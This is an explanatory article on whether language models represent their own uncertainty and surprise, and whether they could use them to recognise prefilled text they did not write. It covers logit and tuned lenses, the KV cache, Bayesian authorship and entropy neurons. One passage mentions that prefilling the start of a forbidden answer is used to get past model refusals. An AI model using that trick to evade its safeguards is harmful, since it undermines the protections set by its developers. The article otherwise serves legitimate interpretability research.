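# Whether language models represent their own uncertainty and surprise, and can use it to tell what they wrote

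## Surprisal, entropy and what it means for a model to represent them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and a sampling routine outside the network draws one. Anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how uncertain the model was before each piece and how unlikely the chosen piece was. It is much less clear whether the network represents these two quantities in its internal activity, whether they affect what it computes later, and whether it can report them in words.

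In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. The experimenter then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, "bread", and asked whether it had said that on purpose or by accident. The model called it an accident. Lindsey argues that to call the word an accident, a model has to estimate in some way how likely it was to produce that word. The model could base this estimate on predictions it made earlier, or work it out afresh by rereading the conversation.

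### From tokens to probabilities

These models are transformers, which split their input into tokens. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model computes a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which at first encodes little more than the token's identity and position. A stack of layers then updates this vector. In each layer, attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024), so researchers often call the running sum the residual stream.

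After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Attention lets a token's hidden state depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones, so the computation for earlier tokens never needs redoing. Instead, the software stores a key and a value for each token at each layer in the KV cache. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to this one, and the value is the information they receive when they do. The computation for later tokens can therefore use some of the information computed while making earlier predictions.

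After the sampler draws a token, the network receives only that token's identity as input. It doesn't receive the probabilities it computed or a label showing who chose the token. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that feeding a finished answer back into a model produces exactly the same hidden states as generating it did. So if Claude had drawn "bread" itself in the same context, every activation would have been the same as when the experimenter typed it. Any evidence the model has of authorship must come from how the word relates to the text around it.

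### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

$$S = -\log p(\text{token})$$

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Work on human reading often uses base 2, which gives bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

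Entropy is the surprisal the model should expect before it sees the token, averaged over its own predictions:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of just four tokens and has read "She drank a cup of". The numbers below are invented.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2.64 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
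| coffee | 1.39 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| cocoa | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| bread | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to the entropy, 0.87 nats. A model that gave all four tokens equal probability would have an entropy of 1.39 nats, and one that gave "tea" a probability of 1 would have an entropy of zero. Entropy can change while the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Doubling every logit in the table, for example, raises the probability of "tea" to 0.92 and cuts the entropy to 0.32 nats.

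Surprisal is also what training minimises. The loss at each position in a training text is $-\sum_v y(v) \log p(v)$, summed over the vocabulary, where $p$ is the model's prediction and the target $y$ puts probability 1 on the token that came and 0 on all the others. Every term with $y(v) = 0$ drops out, which leaves $-\log p(\text{token})$. If the text continues with "coffee", the loss at that position is 1.61 nats. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, use the same equivalence when they treat a network's surprisal as the counterpart of a human reader's delay at an unexpected word. So "token-level loss" in one paper and "surprisal" in another can be the same number. The training program computes this number outside the network and uses it to adjust the weights, so the loss does not directly require the network to keep a record of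 it.

Entropy is fixed as soon as the model has made its prediction (0.87 nats in the example, whichever token follows), while surprisal has no value until a token arrives. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) used this difference to study human readers in *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*. They reasoned that a word's surprisal can affect readers only once they have seen the word, whereas its entropy could affect them beforehand, for example when they skip a word. Using a language model to estimate both, they found that entropy helped to predict reading times in three of four datasets even after they had accounted for surprisal. Similarly, inside a transformer, the relevant quantity at the token "of" is the entropy of the prediction for the next token, and at "coffee" it is the surprisal of "coffee" itself.

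A high surprisal does not by itself mean that a prediction went wrong. In the four-way guess with equal probabilities, every possible token has a surprisal of 1.39 nats, which is also the entropy, or expected surprisal. Some experiments therefore use the excess surprisal, which is the surprisal minus the entropy.

An outside observer with access to a model's weights can compute surprisal and entropy exactly. The figures are rougher through a commercial interface. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, so entropy computed from them is probably slightly too low.

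### Confidence in an answer is something else

Kumaran and colleagues define confidence as a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. This differs from token probability, although the two are often correlated. Asked who wrote *Hamlet*, a model might begin with "William", "Shakespeare", "It" or "The". Its entropy at the first token could be high even though all four openings lead to the same answer. A popular misconception may also be a very probable continuation despite being false. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue more generally against reading token probabilities as probabilities of events in the world, because different stages of training and different uses of a model call for different output distributions.

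*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) scored five models' answers to mathematics and science questions by how concentrated the next-token predictions were. The scores were better at identifying questions a model tended to get right than at separating its right and wrong answers to the same question, and for one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, they were close to useless at the latter. The scores also varied for reasons that have little to do with correctness. Predictions were more concentrated at punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits than at ordinary words, and at the later pieces of a word than at its first, presumably because finishing a word is easier than choosing one.

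Researchers can also ask for confidence directly, by having a model state a percentage or rate a proposed answer as true or false. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) surveys comparisons between stated confidence and token probability and finds mixed results on which is the better guide. Well-judged percentages therefore don't show that a model can read its own entropy, since it may be judging its answers by other means.

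### Inserted text, and text the model wrote

The "bread" in the opening case was a prefill, which is text that someone other than the model puts in the assistant's turn, the part of a conversation where the model's replies go. Anthropic's documentation describes how developers can constrain part of a response by ending a request with a partial reply, which the model then continues. Some models no longer accept such requests and return an error. People also use prefills to get around a model's refusals, by writing the start of the forbidden answer. An insertion can fill the whole turn or only its beginning, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains both possibilities to models before asking them whether their earlier replies were genuine. When only the beginning is inserted, the model writes the rest of the turn, but the insertion influences what it writes.

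Text is on-policy for a model if that model sampled it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a person, a web page or another model. Whether text is on-policy also depends on its context. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) took the opening "Haggis is", which a model had produced when asked to describe haggis, and placed it after a request to think of any food. They count it as off-policy there because the model had not sampled it in reply to that request.

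Surprisal could help to tell the two kinds of text apart because, when a model samples from its own unaltered probabilities, its average surprisal equals its entropy. In the tea example that average is 0.87 nats, whereas inserting one of the four tokens at random would give an average of 1.99 nats. A gap of that size would be easy to detect over a long passage, but a single token is weak evidence. The model itself would draw "cocoa" or "bread" one time in ten, and an inserted "tea" would not stand out. The sampling settings also matter, because software that favours the most probable tokens pushes the surprisal of the model's own text below the entropy.

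### Decodable, used, reportable

In machine learning, "representation" can mean almost any activity between a network's input and its output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a stricter standard. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so supports robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink for someone who uses it only to find their way, because they are not using that information. Evidence on surprisal and entropy faces similar tests, and can pass some but fail others.

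The easiest test is decoding. A researcher trains a probe, a small model that tries to predict surprisal or entropy from hidden states. If it succeeds on new text, the hidden states contain that information. This can be a modest finding, because the final hidden state determines the logits and therefore the entropy. A result is more interesting when a simple probe succeeds at an earlier layer. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) points out that if different inputs always lead to different internal representations, then anything that can be extracted from the input can also be extracted from the representation. A sufficiently capable probe might therefore be doing the calculation itself. Even a quantity that the network did compute may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which no later step uses. Belinkov (2021),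 in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method.

To find out whether the model uses the quantity, an experimenter has to change it and see what else changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution or fixes it at its average; steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states. The results of these interventions can disagree with those of probes in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, but replacing that activity did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing it changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Language models can show the first mismatch for uncertainty. G. and Lindsey could easily decode entropy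 from the hidden states of a Llama model, but steering along the directions they found barely changed the entropy of its output.

An intervention can show that a component affects a model's output without showing what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Suppose that pushing a hidden state in some direction makes the next prediction less certain. The direction might encode surprise, or the push might have disrupted the computation. To tell these apart, researchers need to predict which outputs should change, by how much, and which should stay the same. A null result is also ambiguous, because other components can partly compensate for one that has been removed.

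Reporting a quantity is harder than using it, because a network can use a quantity at every step and still have no way to put it into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that models can report only a small part of what they process. A correct report may also have nothing to do with the internal state it describes. A model that says "I was unsure" after every question about an obscure date will often be right, even if its entropy has no effect on what it says. Lindsey therefore requires that a report be accurate, that it change when the internal state changes, and that this influence not run through text the model has already written and can reread.

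Finally, a model that can report its surprise might still judge whether it wrote a passage by style or subject instead. Surprise could also affect the judgement of a model that cannot report it. In the "bread" example, a correct judgement is weak evidence that the model used its surprise, since a person reading the transcript would also find the word an odd reply. To show that the model relied on its own surprise, an experiment has to change that surprise without changing the visible text, and test whether the judgement changes too.

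## Where a transformer could compute its own surprise

Calculating a token's surprisal requires the model's finished prediction and the token that followed it. A transformer never has both in one place, because it finishes the prediction in the last layer at one position and receives the token as input to the first layer at the next position. Any internal estimate of surprise has to combine the new token with whatever the model can still recover of its earlier prediction.

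### The finished prediction stays where it was made

An informal post on the blog kindgracekind discusses how a model might still notice an inserted word. Suppose a model has written "You're absolutely" and is about to continue with "right", but someone inserts "wrong". Assume each word is one token and the model has 32 layers. The hidden state at "absolutely" must pass through all 32 layers before the model's prediction is finished. The model then processes "wrong" at the next position, starting from layer 1. In each layer, attention at "wrong" can read the keys and values for "absolutely", which the model computed from the hidden state as it entered that same layer. Layer 20 at "wrong" therefore reads what "absolutely" held after 19 layers, and layer 32 reads what it held after 31. No later token reads the output of layer 32, because there is no further attention layer. Entropy neurons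 adjust the model's confidence in the final layer, so later tokens can't read that adjustment either.

So a comparison made at a later layer uses a better prediction but leaves less computation to make use of the result. At layer 10 the prediction is still rough, but 22 layers remain in which the result can affect what the model writes next. At layer 32 the prediction is nearly complete, but almost no computation remains. The model can also make the comparison at a token much later in the conversation, such as one in a question about who wrote the text. There it can read the stored states of both "absolutely" and "wrong", but not the finished prediction.

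Attention is well suited to part of this job. The score between two positions is a dot product, so an attention head could give a high score when the prediction stored at "absolutely" points towards the token that arrived. But a match score is not yet a surprisal. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$S = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_{\text{token}}$$

The second term is the logit of the token that arrived, which a match score could approximate. The first term depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. It was 3.00 in the earlier tea example, so "bread", with a logit of 0, had a surprisal of 3.00 nats. If every other logit had been much lower, "bread" would have had hardly any surprisal, even with the same logit. The first term doesn't depend on which token arrives, so the model could in principle summarise it at the previous position. Otherwise it has to estimate how high the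 other tokens' logits were.

A model might also judge how surprising a word is without using its earlier prediction. The lower layers at "wrong" can attend directly to "You're" and "absolutely", and training on a lot of text could teach them that "wrong" is an unusual continuation. The blog post describes a related method, which it calls speaker detection. For example, a model can predict a thread of blog comments more easily if it can tell where one writer stops and another starts. This method would work just as well on two human writers, and it doesn't need the model's earlier predictions.

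### How much of the prediction is ready in time

*interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, the usual way to see a model's unfinished prediction. It converts the hidden state from an intermediate layer into token probabilities, using the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end. In GPT-2, this usually produced a "pretty good guess" by the middle layers, which later layers refined. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess would have completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers settled on "autoregressive".

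The logit lens worked less well on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that its top guess in BLOOM and OPT-125M was often just the token the model had last read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's average final predictions by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. An intermediate layer may hold a prediction in a form that the final matrix can't decode. Their tuned lens therefore trains a simple translation for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. Training the translation on the correct next token instead could have taught it things the model didn't know.

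The tuned lens was more accurate than the logit lens, and its predictions tended to converge smoothly on the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions in the hidden states that most influenced the lens, and found that this tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. This is some evidence that the model uses the information the tuned lens decodes. A model may not use what a researcher can decode from it, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes for the logit lens.

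Results from the tuned lens suggest that the lowest layers have very little to compare a new token with. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) examined Pythia-6.9B as it read text from Wikipedia. After the first layer, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the last layer. Later layers changed around 80% of those early guesses. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) found that next-token prediction in OPT-1.3b began to improve sharply only at layer 17 of 24, while the change was more gradual in Pythia.

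Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, come closest to measuring the prediction available for comparison at each layer. They calculated the surprisal of each word in eight collections of English text using the tuned-lens prediction from every layer of ten models. Depending on the model, between 60% and 89% of words reached 90% of their total change in surprisal only in the top fifth of the network. On average, though, the change was centred at or somewhat below the middle of the network, so a comparison halfway up could use a partly formed prediction.

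Such a comparison would also make systematic mistakes. Some of the words Riccio and Maturo studied ended with similar surprisals but reached them at different depths. Those that settled late kept a high surprisal through more of the network, so halfway up they would look more surprising than they did at the end. *interpreting GPT* describes an extreme case, in which a passage used "when people say plasma" and then repeated the phrase up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word became its top prediction only in the very last layers. A mid-layer comparison could mistake a correctly predicted word like this for an unexpected one.

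The errors should be smaller for some words than others. Gupta and colleagues found that predictions of function words and punctuation settled in early layers, while nouns and verbs needed more layers. In factual answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers. At an intermediate layer, a wrong word after "New" should therefore be easier to detect than an unexpected choice of city.

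Predictions made more than one token ahead could help a transformer compute its own surprise. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single hidden state from GPT-J-6B, transplanted it into a separate run of the model with a specially trained prompt, and checked whether that run could produce the token after next. It matched the original model's choice about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only which tokens commonly follow each other. The middle layers worked best. Predictions about a new token can therefore already be stored at several earlier positions, in layers low enough for later layers to use them. However, Pal and colleagues tested only passages where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably inflated the result.

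A second post on kindgracekind makes a similar suggestion. As a model writes, each sampled token tends to fit the expectations set by earlier tokens. Inserted text would break this continuity, which the post calls the "expectation-result flow". In its example, "wrong" clashes with "absolutely" and with what "You're" led the model to expect. Lens studies show that models of up to 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, contain the information needed for such a check, but they don't show that any model performs it. G. and Lindsey's later experiments on a representation of surprise in Llama bear more directly on whether models perform this check.

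### Sampled and inserted tokens produce the same activations

As with "bread" earlier, an ordinary transformer that had written "wrong" itself would have no trace of having chosen it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that the prompt is the first part of the token sequence and has "no special status once generation starts". Text in the assistant's turn has no special status either. The markers between turns are also tokens, and a prefill in the assistant's turn follows the same ones as a genuine reply.

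The proof goes layer by layer, like the argument *Knowledge Packs* (2026) uses to show that later tokens cannot change the stored keys and values of earlier ones. Before the first layer, a hidden state depends only on the token and its position, so two runs over the same tokens start with identical hidden states. Each layer applies fixed weights to the states at a position and the positions before it, so identical inputs give identical outputs, which become the inputs to the next layer. The hidden states are therefore the same at every layer, regardless of who chose the tokens. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) concludes more generally that the KV cache contains no information beyond the tokens themselves.

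*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) proposes that a publisher process a document once and let other people load the resulting cache, provided they run the same model in the same numerical format. This works because the model's later computation doesn't depend on who produced the cache.

Real computers don't quite meet the conditions of the proof, because they round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same prompt can give different outputs depending on how many other users' requests the server processes with it. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared runs that used a KV cache with runs that recomputed everything, and found that they diverged enough to change some of the tokens chosen with 16-bit numbers but not with 32-bit numbers. Since servers usually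 process a prompt in bulk and a reply one token at a time, rounding could leave small differences between inserted and generated text. These differences would be a poor clue to authorship, because they vary with the hardware and the server's load, and because software often processes a model's own earlier replies in bulk when a conversation resumes.

Other exceptions matter more, because they change the tokens or change the calculation:

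- **Removed reasoning.** Some systems delete a model's private reasoning before the next turn. The model sampled its answer with that reasoning in view but rereads it without, so its activations differ and a perfectly genuine answer may now look surprising.
- **Hidden formatting.** In one of the tests in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, the evaluation software had added invisible tags to replies by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text.
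- **Altered activations.** In *Latent Introspection* (2026), experimenters steered a model while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then stopped and asked about it. The text was the same as in an unsteered conversation, but the cache still carried the effect of the steering.
- **Richer inputs.** Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, tested a method that feeds back a blend of the sampled token and the other candidates. In the tea example, with one of the weightings they used, a model that drew "bread" would receive an input of about 70% "bread" and 22% "tea". Text sampled this way would differ from the same text typed in as ordinary tokens.

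The author of the second kindgracekind post distrusts experiments that alter a model's activations and wants to disrupt the expectation-result flow without changing the text. This is difficult because a model's activations normally depend only on the tokens. One proposed experiment is to let a model write something, add a prefix such as a few spaces in front of it, and see whether the model gets worse at spotting insertions. But a model keeps no separate flow from the time of writing that the prefix could break. It recalculates its expectations from the new sequence, and if the spaces barely affect them, the check should work as before. If the spaces do change those expectations, they may also affect speaker detection. The post also suggests testing whether each of two models is better at finding insertions in its own writing, but concedes that a model's familiarity with its own style could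 explain such an advantage.

### From surprise to authorship

A model has to infer authorship from how well the text fits what it would have written, and excess surprisal is one measure of that fit. It averages zero when the model samples from its own unaltered distribution, because the expected surprisal then equals the entropy:

$$E[S - H] = \sum_v p(v)\,[-\log p(v)] - H = H - H = 0$$

This holds at every step, whatever came before, so the total excess over a passage also averages zero. In the tea example, the surprisal of a single sampled token has a standard deviation of 0.86 nats, so over 25 independent choices like that one, the total excess would typically differ from zero by about 4 nats. If someone picked among the four words at random instead, the total excess would average 28 nats. Real text is more complicated because its predictions vary and depend on one another.

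Excess surprisal is nevertheless an incomplete test of authorship, because it takes no account of who else might have written the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model wrote a passage are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the passage under the model divided by its probability under the alternative source. In logarithms, the evidence adds up token by token:

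$$\log \frac{p_{\text{own}}(\text{text})}{p_{\text{other}}(\text{text})} = \sum_t \left( S_t^{\text{other}} - S_t^{\text{own}} \right)$$

The two surprisals are for the same token, one under each source. The total favours the model if it is positive and the other source if it is negative. The invented cases below start from even odds.

| Text | Probability under the model | Probability under the other source | Model's total surprisal (nats) | Log-likelihood ratio | Probability the model wrote it |
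|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens that suit the other source better | 0.05 each | 0.5 each | 9.0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| One rare word | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0 | 50% |
| Twenty tokens of a famous speech | 0.99 each | 0.99 each | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |

In the first case, each token is ten times as likely under the other source, so three tokens give odds of a thousand to one against the model having written them. The rare word is very surprising, but it would be just as surprising from the other source, so it is no evidence of who wrote it. The speech hardly surprises the model, but anyone who had memorised it would produce the same words. A model that attributed surprising text to the other source and predictable text to itself would be overconfident in the last two cases, even when its answer was right.

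The chance that the model wrote a passage also depends on how often passages are inserted. If only about one passage in a thousand were inserted, the three tokens in the first case would leave roughly an even chance that the model wrote them.

Low surprise can even be evidence that the model did not write the text. In the tea example, text from a source that always writes "tea" would have a surprisal of 0.36 nats per token under the model, well below the entropy of 0.87. But the model would choose "tea" only 70% of the time, so the other source is about 35 times as likely as the model to produce ten independent "teas" in a row.

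To use the full likelihood ratio, a model needs some estimate of how other people and other models write. It could learn this from pretraining on text by many authors. For instance, it might compare how likely a passage is from its assistant persona with how likely it is from another character. Without such an estimate, excess surprisal is a reasonable substitute when the inserted text comes from a source that often makes choices to which the model assigns low probability.

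### How sampling settings shift the baseline

The calculation so far assumes a temperature of 1. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a value of 1 leaves the model's own distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures favour tokens that were already likely. At a temperature of 0.5, which doubles every logit, the model's choices in the tea example would have an average surprisal of 0.48 nats under the original distribution, so its own writing would have an average excess of about −0.40 nats per token. Temperatures above 1 shift probability towards less likely tokens and make the average excess positive.

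This complication arises in practice. Zhuang and colleagues ran two of their four benchmarks at a temperature of 0.6, with a cutoff that kept only the most likely tokens that together covered 95% of the probability. A cutoff can turn an unlikely token from weak evidence into proof that the text came from somewhere else. With a 90% cutoff in the tea example, the software would choose between "tea" and "coffee" and could never draw "bread", so a single "bread" would have to come from another source. The model could draw that conclusion only if it knew about the cutoff, and the network doesn't receive the sampling settings as an input.

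The model could perhaps pick up some of this from the text. G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web pages at different temperatures. Its entropy stayed roughly flat as it wrote at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature. They interpret this as a sign that a run of unsurprising tokens makes the model more confident about what comes next. Low-temperature text also tends to repeat itself, which would make it easier to predict. Either way, the entropy that the model could compare its next surprise with changes as it writes.

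## Neurons that adjust confidence

A model can become more or less confident in its prediction without changing which token it ranks first. In several families of models, a handful of neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, specialise in this. Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by that number and adds the result to the hidden state. Experiments on entropy neurons give some of the clearest evidence of how a language model controls its own uncertainty.

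### Large weights with little effect on the logits

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, came across neurons of this kind while browsing GPT-2 with a visualisation tool. In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but applying the logit lens to those weights gave token probabilities closer to uniform than usual, so the neurons did not seem to favour particular tokens strongly. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons added a sort of constant bias to the hidden state. They didn't test this by altering the neurons, nor did they connect the neurons with entropy.

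*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) found such a neuron in a different way, by examining the neurons with the largest weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably doing something useful. In the paper's GPT-2 Medium model, most of these neurons responded to the beginning of the text, but the fifteenth largest was unusual. The paper calls it 23.945 because it is neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer when counting from zero.

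Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding, the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, gives a rough measure of how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit. For neuron 23.945, these effects varied less across the vocabulary than for any other neuron in the model. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so this neuron appeared to do almost nothing, despite its large weights.

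Gurnee and colleagues then fixed the activation of neuron 23.945 at higher and higher values, and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the activation of 23.945 increased the entropy of the prediction, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They found a neuron one layer earlier, 22.2882, that wrote in nearly the opposite direction and lowered the entropy. They warned that forcing a neuron to a chosen value doesn't show what the model normally uses it for. In some cases, raising the activation of 23.945 lowered the entropy.

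### How extra length makes a prediction less certain

The explanation lies in a step between the last layer and the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the formula leaves out a learned scaling and shift. Llama models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean but rescales the vector in much the same way. Both methods produce a vector of about the same length however long the hidden state was, so if one part of the hidden state grows, all the other parts shrink in the normalized vector.

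Suppose a hidden state has length 1 and lies entirely in directions that affect the logits. A neuron adds 1.73 units in a perpendicular direction that has no direct effect on the logits. The total length becomes $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.73^2} = 2$, so normalisation divides everything by twice as much as before, which halves the original part of the state and therefore every logit. The table shows what this does to the earlier tea example.

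| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Surprisal before (nats) | Logit after | Probability after | Surprisal after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2.64 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.32 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| coffee | 1.39 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| cocoa | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.13 | 2.05 |
| bread | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.13 | 2.05 |

The entropy rises from 0.87 to 1.23 nats, and the ranking stays the same. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would have the same effect, but here the network makes the adjustment itself and can vary it from token to token.

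The adjustment raises the loss by 0.37 nats if "tea", the likely word, comes next, and lowers it by 0.95 nats if "bread", an unlikely one, does. Whether this reduces the average loss depends on how accurate the original probabilities were. If they were right, the average loss would rise from 0.87 to 0.98 nats. But if the model was overconfident, and "tea" really came next only 50% of the time, "coffee" 20%, and "cocoa" and "bread" 15% each, the average loss would fall from 1.40 to 1.25 nats.

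A neuron can also lower entropy through the same geometry. If the hidden state already has a large component in the ignored direction, a neuron that writes in the opposite direction cancels some of it. The vector gets shorter, normalisation divides by a smaller number, and the logits grow. This may be why 22.2882 makes predictions more confident. It could also explain some cases where raising 23.945 lowered the entropy, since the effect depends on what is already in the hidden state.

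### Testing the mechanism

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, starting with GPT-2 Small. They first looked for directions in the hidden state that barely affect the unembedding's output. To find them, they used a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular input directions and measures how strongly the matrix responds to each. GPT-2 Small's hidden state has 768 dimensions, and the strengths dropped almost to zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have hardly any direct effect on the logits. They call these directions the effective null space of the unembedding. The six entropy neurons they studied wrote almost exclusively into it.

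The existence of this null space is surprising because the model has only 768 dimensions to tell apart 50,257 tokens. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training and so encourages the model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream. The version with dropout had a more pronounced null space.

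They then measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through the normalisation. For the total effect (TE), they fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the absolute change in loss. For the direct effect (DE), they did the same but kept LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. The share of the effect that depends on the change in the divisor is then

$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}$$

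Stolfo and colleagues ran this test on 25,600 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages, comparing the six entropy neurons with 100 random ones. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Researchers could therefore easily miss such neurons if they used a common method that estimates a component's importance from its direct contribution to the logits and treats the divisor as fixed.

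The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The change in the divisor accounted for around 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

The neurons' behaviour on ordinary text fits the insurance account. Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, by capping its activation at its average. Without the cap, the neuron slightly raised the loss when the model's prediction was right, but greatly lowered it on some confident mistakes. On one web page, for example, GPT-2 wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar effect.

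The neuron could not have detected that mistake, because the next token was not yet available. At most, it can respond to features of contexts where the model tends to be overconfident.

### Entropy neurons on repeated text

Repetition is one such sign. When a passage repeats, the next token is usually easy to predict, but a model that is too confident the repetition will continue incurs a large loss when it ends. Induction heads help transformers continue repeated text. After "Mr. Smith ... Mr.", an induction head attends to the word that followed "Mr." last time and makes "Smith" more likely.

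Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from C4 and fed each one to GPT-2 Small twice in a row. Loss and entropy both fell during the second copy, as expected, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers then capped each neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first. Capping neuron 11.2378 had the largest effect, reducing entropy by up to 70%, which shows that this neuron had been limiting the model's confidence on the repeated passage.

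The effect was smaller on natural text. In 1,000 passages from C4 that repeated a six-token sequence, capping 11.2378 reduced entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, was most active during the first few tokens of a repetition. This makes sense because, in the "Mr. Smith" example, a single repeated "Mr." is weak evidence that "Smith" will follow again.

To find out what activates these neurons, the researchers disabled induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling the most important head, in layer 5, cut the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Disabling two more heads brought the activation close to its level during the first copy. Disabling other heads from the same layers had little effect.

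An induction head's output contains information about the particular token it is copying, but may also contain a general signal that the text is repeating. Stolfo and colleagues separated the two by replacing the head's output at each position with its average output over the second copy, which removes information about particular tokens. The activation of neuron 11.2378 only fell from about 9 to about 8, so most of it seems to depend on the general signal.

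The rest of the circuit is less clear. Adding the same average output during the first copy, where nothing was repeating, barely activated the neurons. The researchers suggest that later components may combine the signal with other evidence of repetition, such as the output of heads that detect duplicate tokens. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads did not seem to act mainly through a direct connection. The strongest direct contributions came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in the last layer.

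### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by shifting its prediction toward how often each token appears in the training data. Stolfo and colleagues looked for this in Pythia-410M, whose training data is public, so they could count the tokens in it. Predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to those frequencies.

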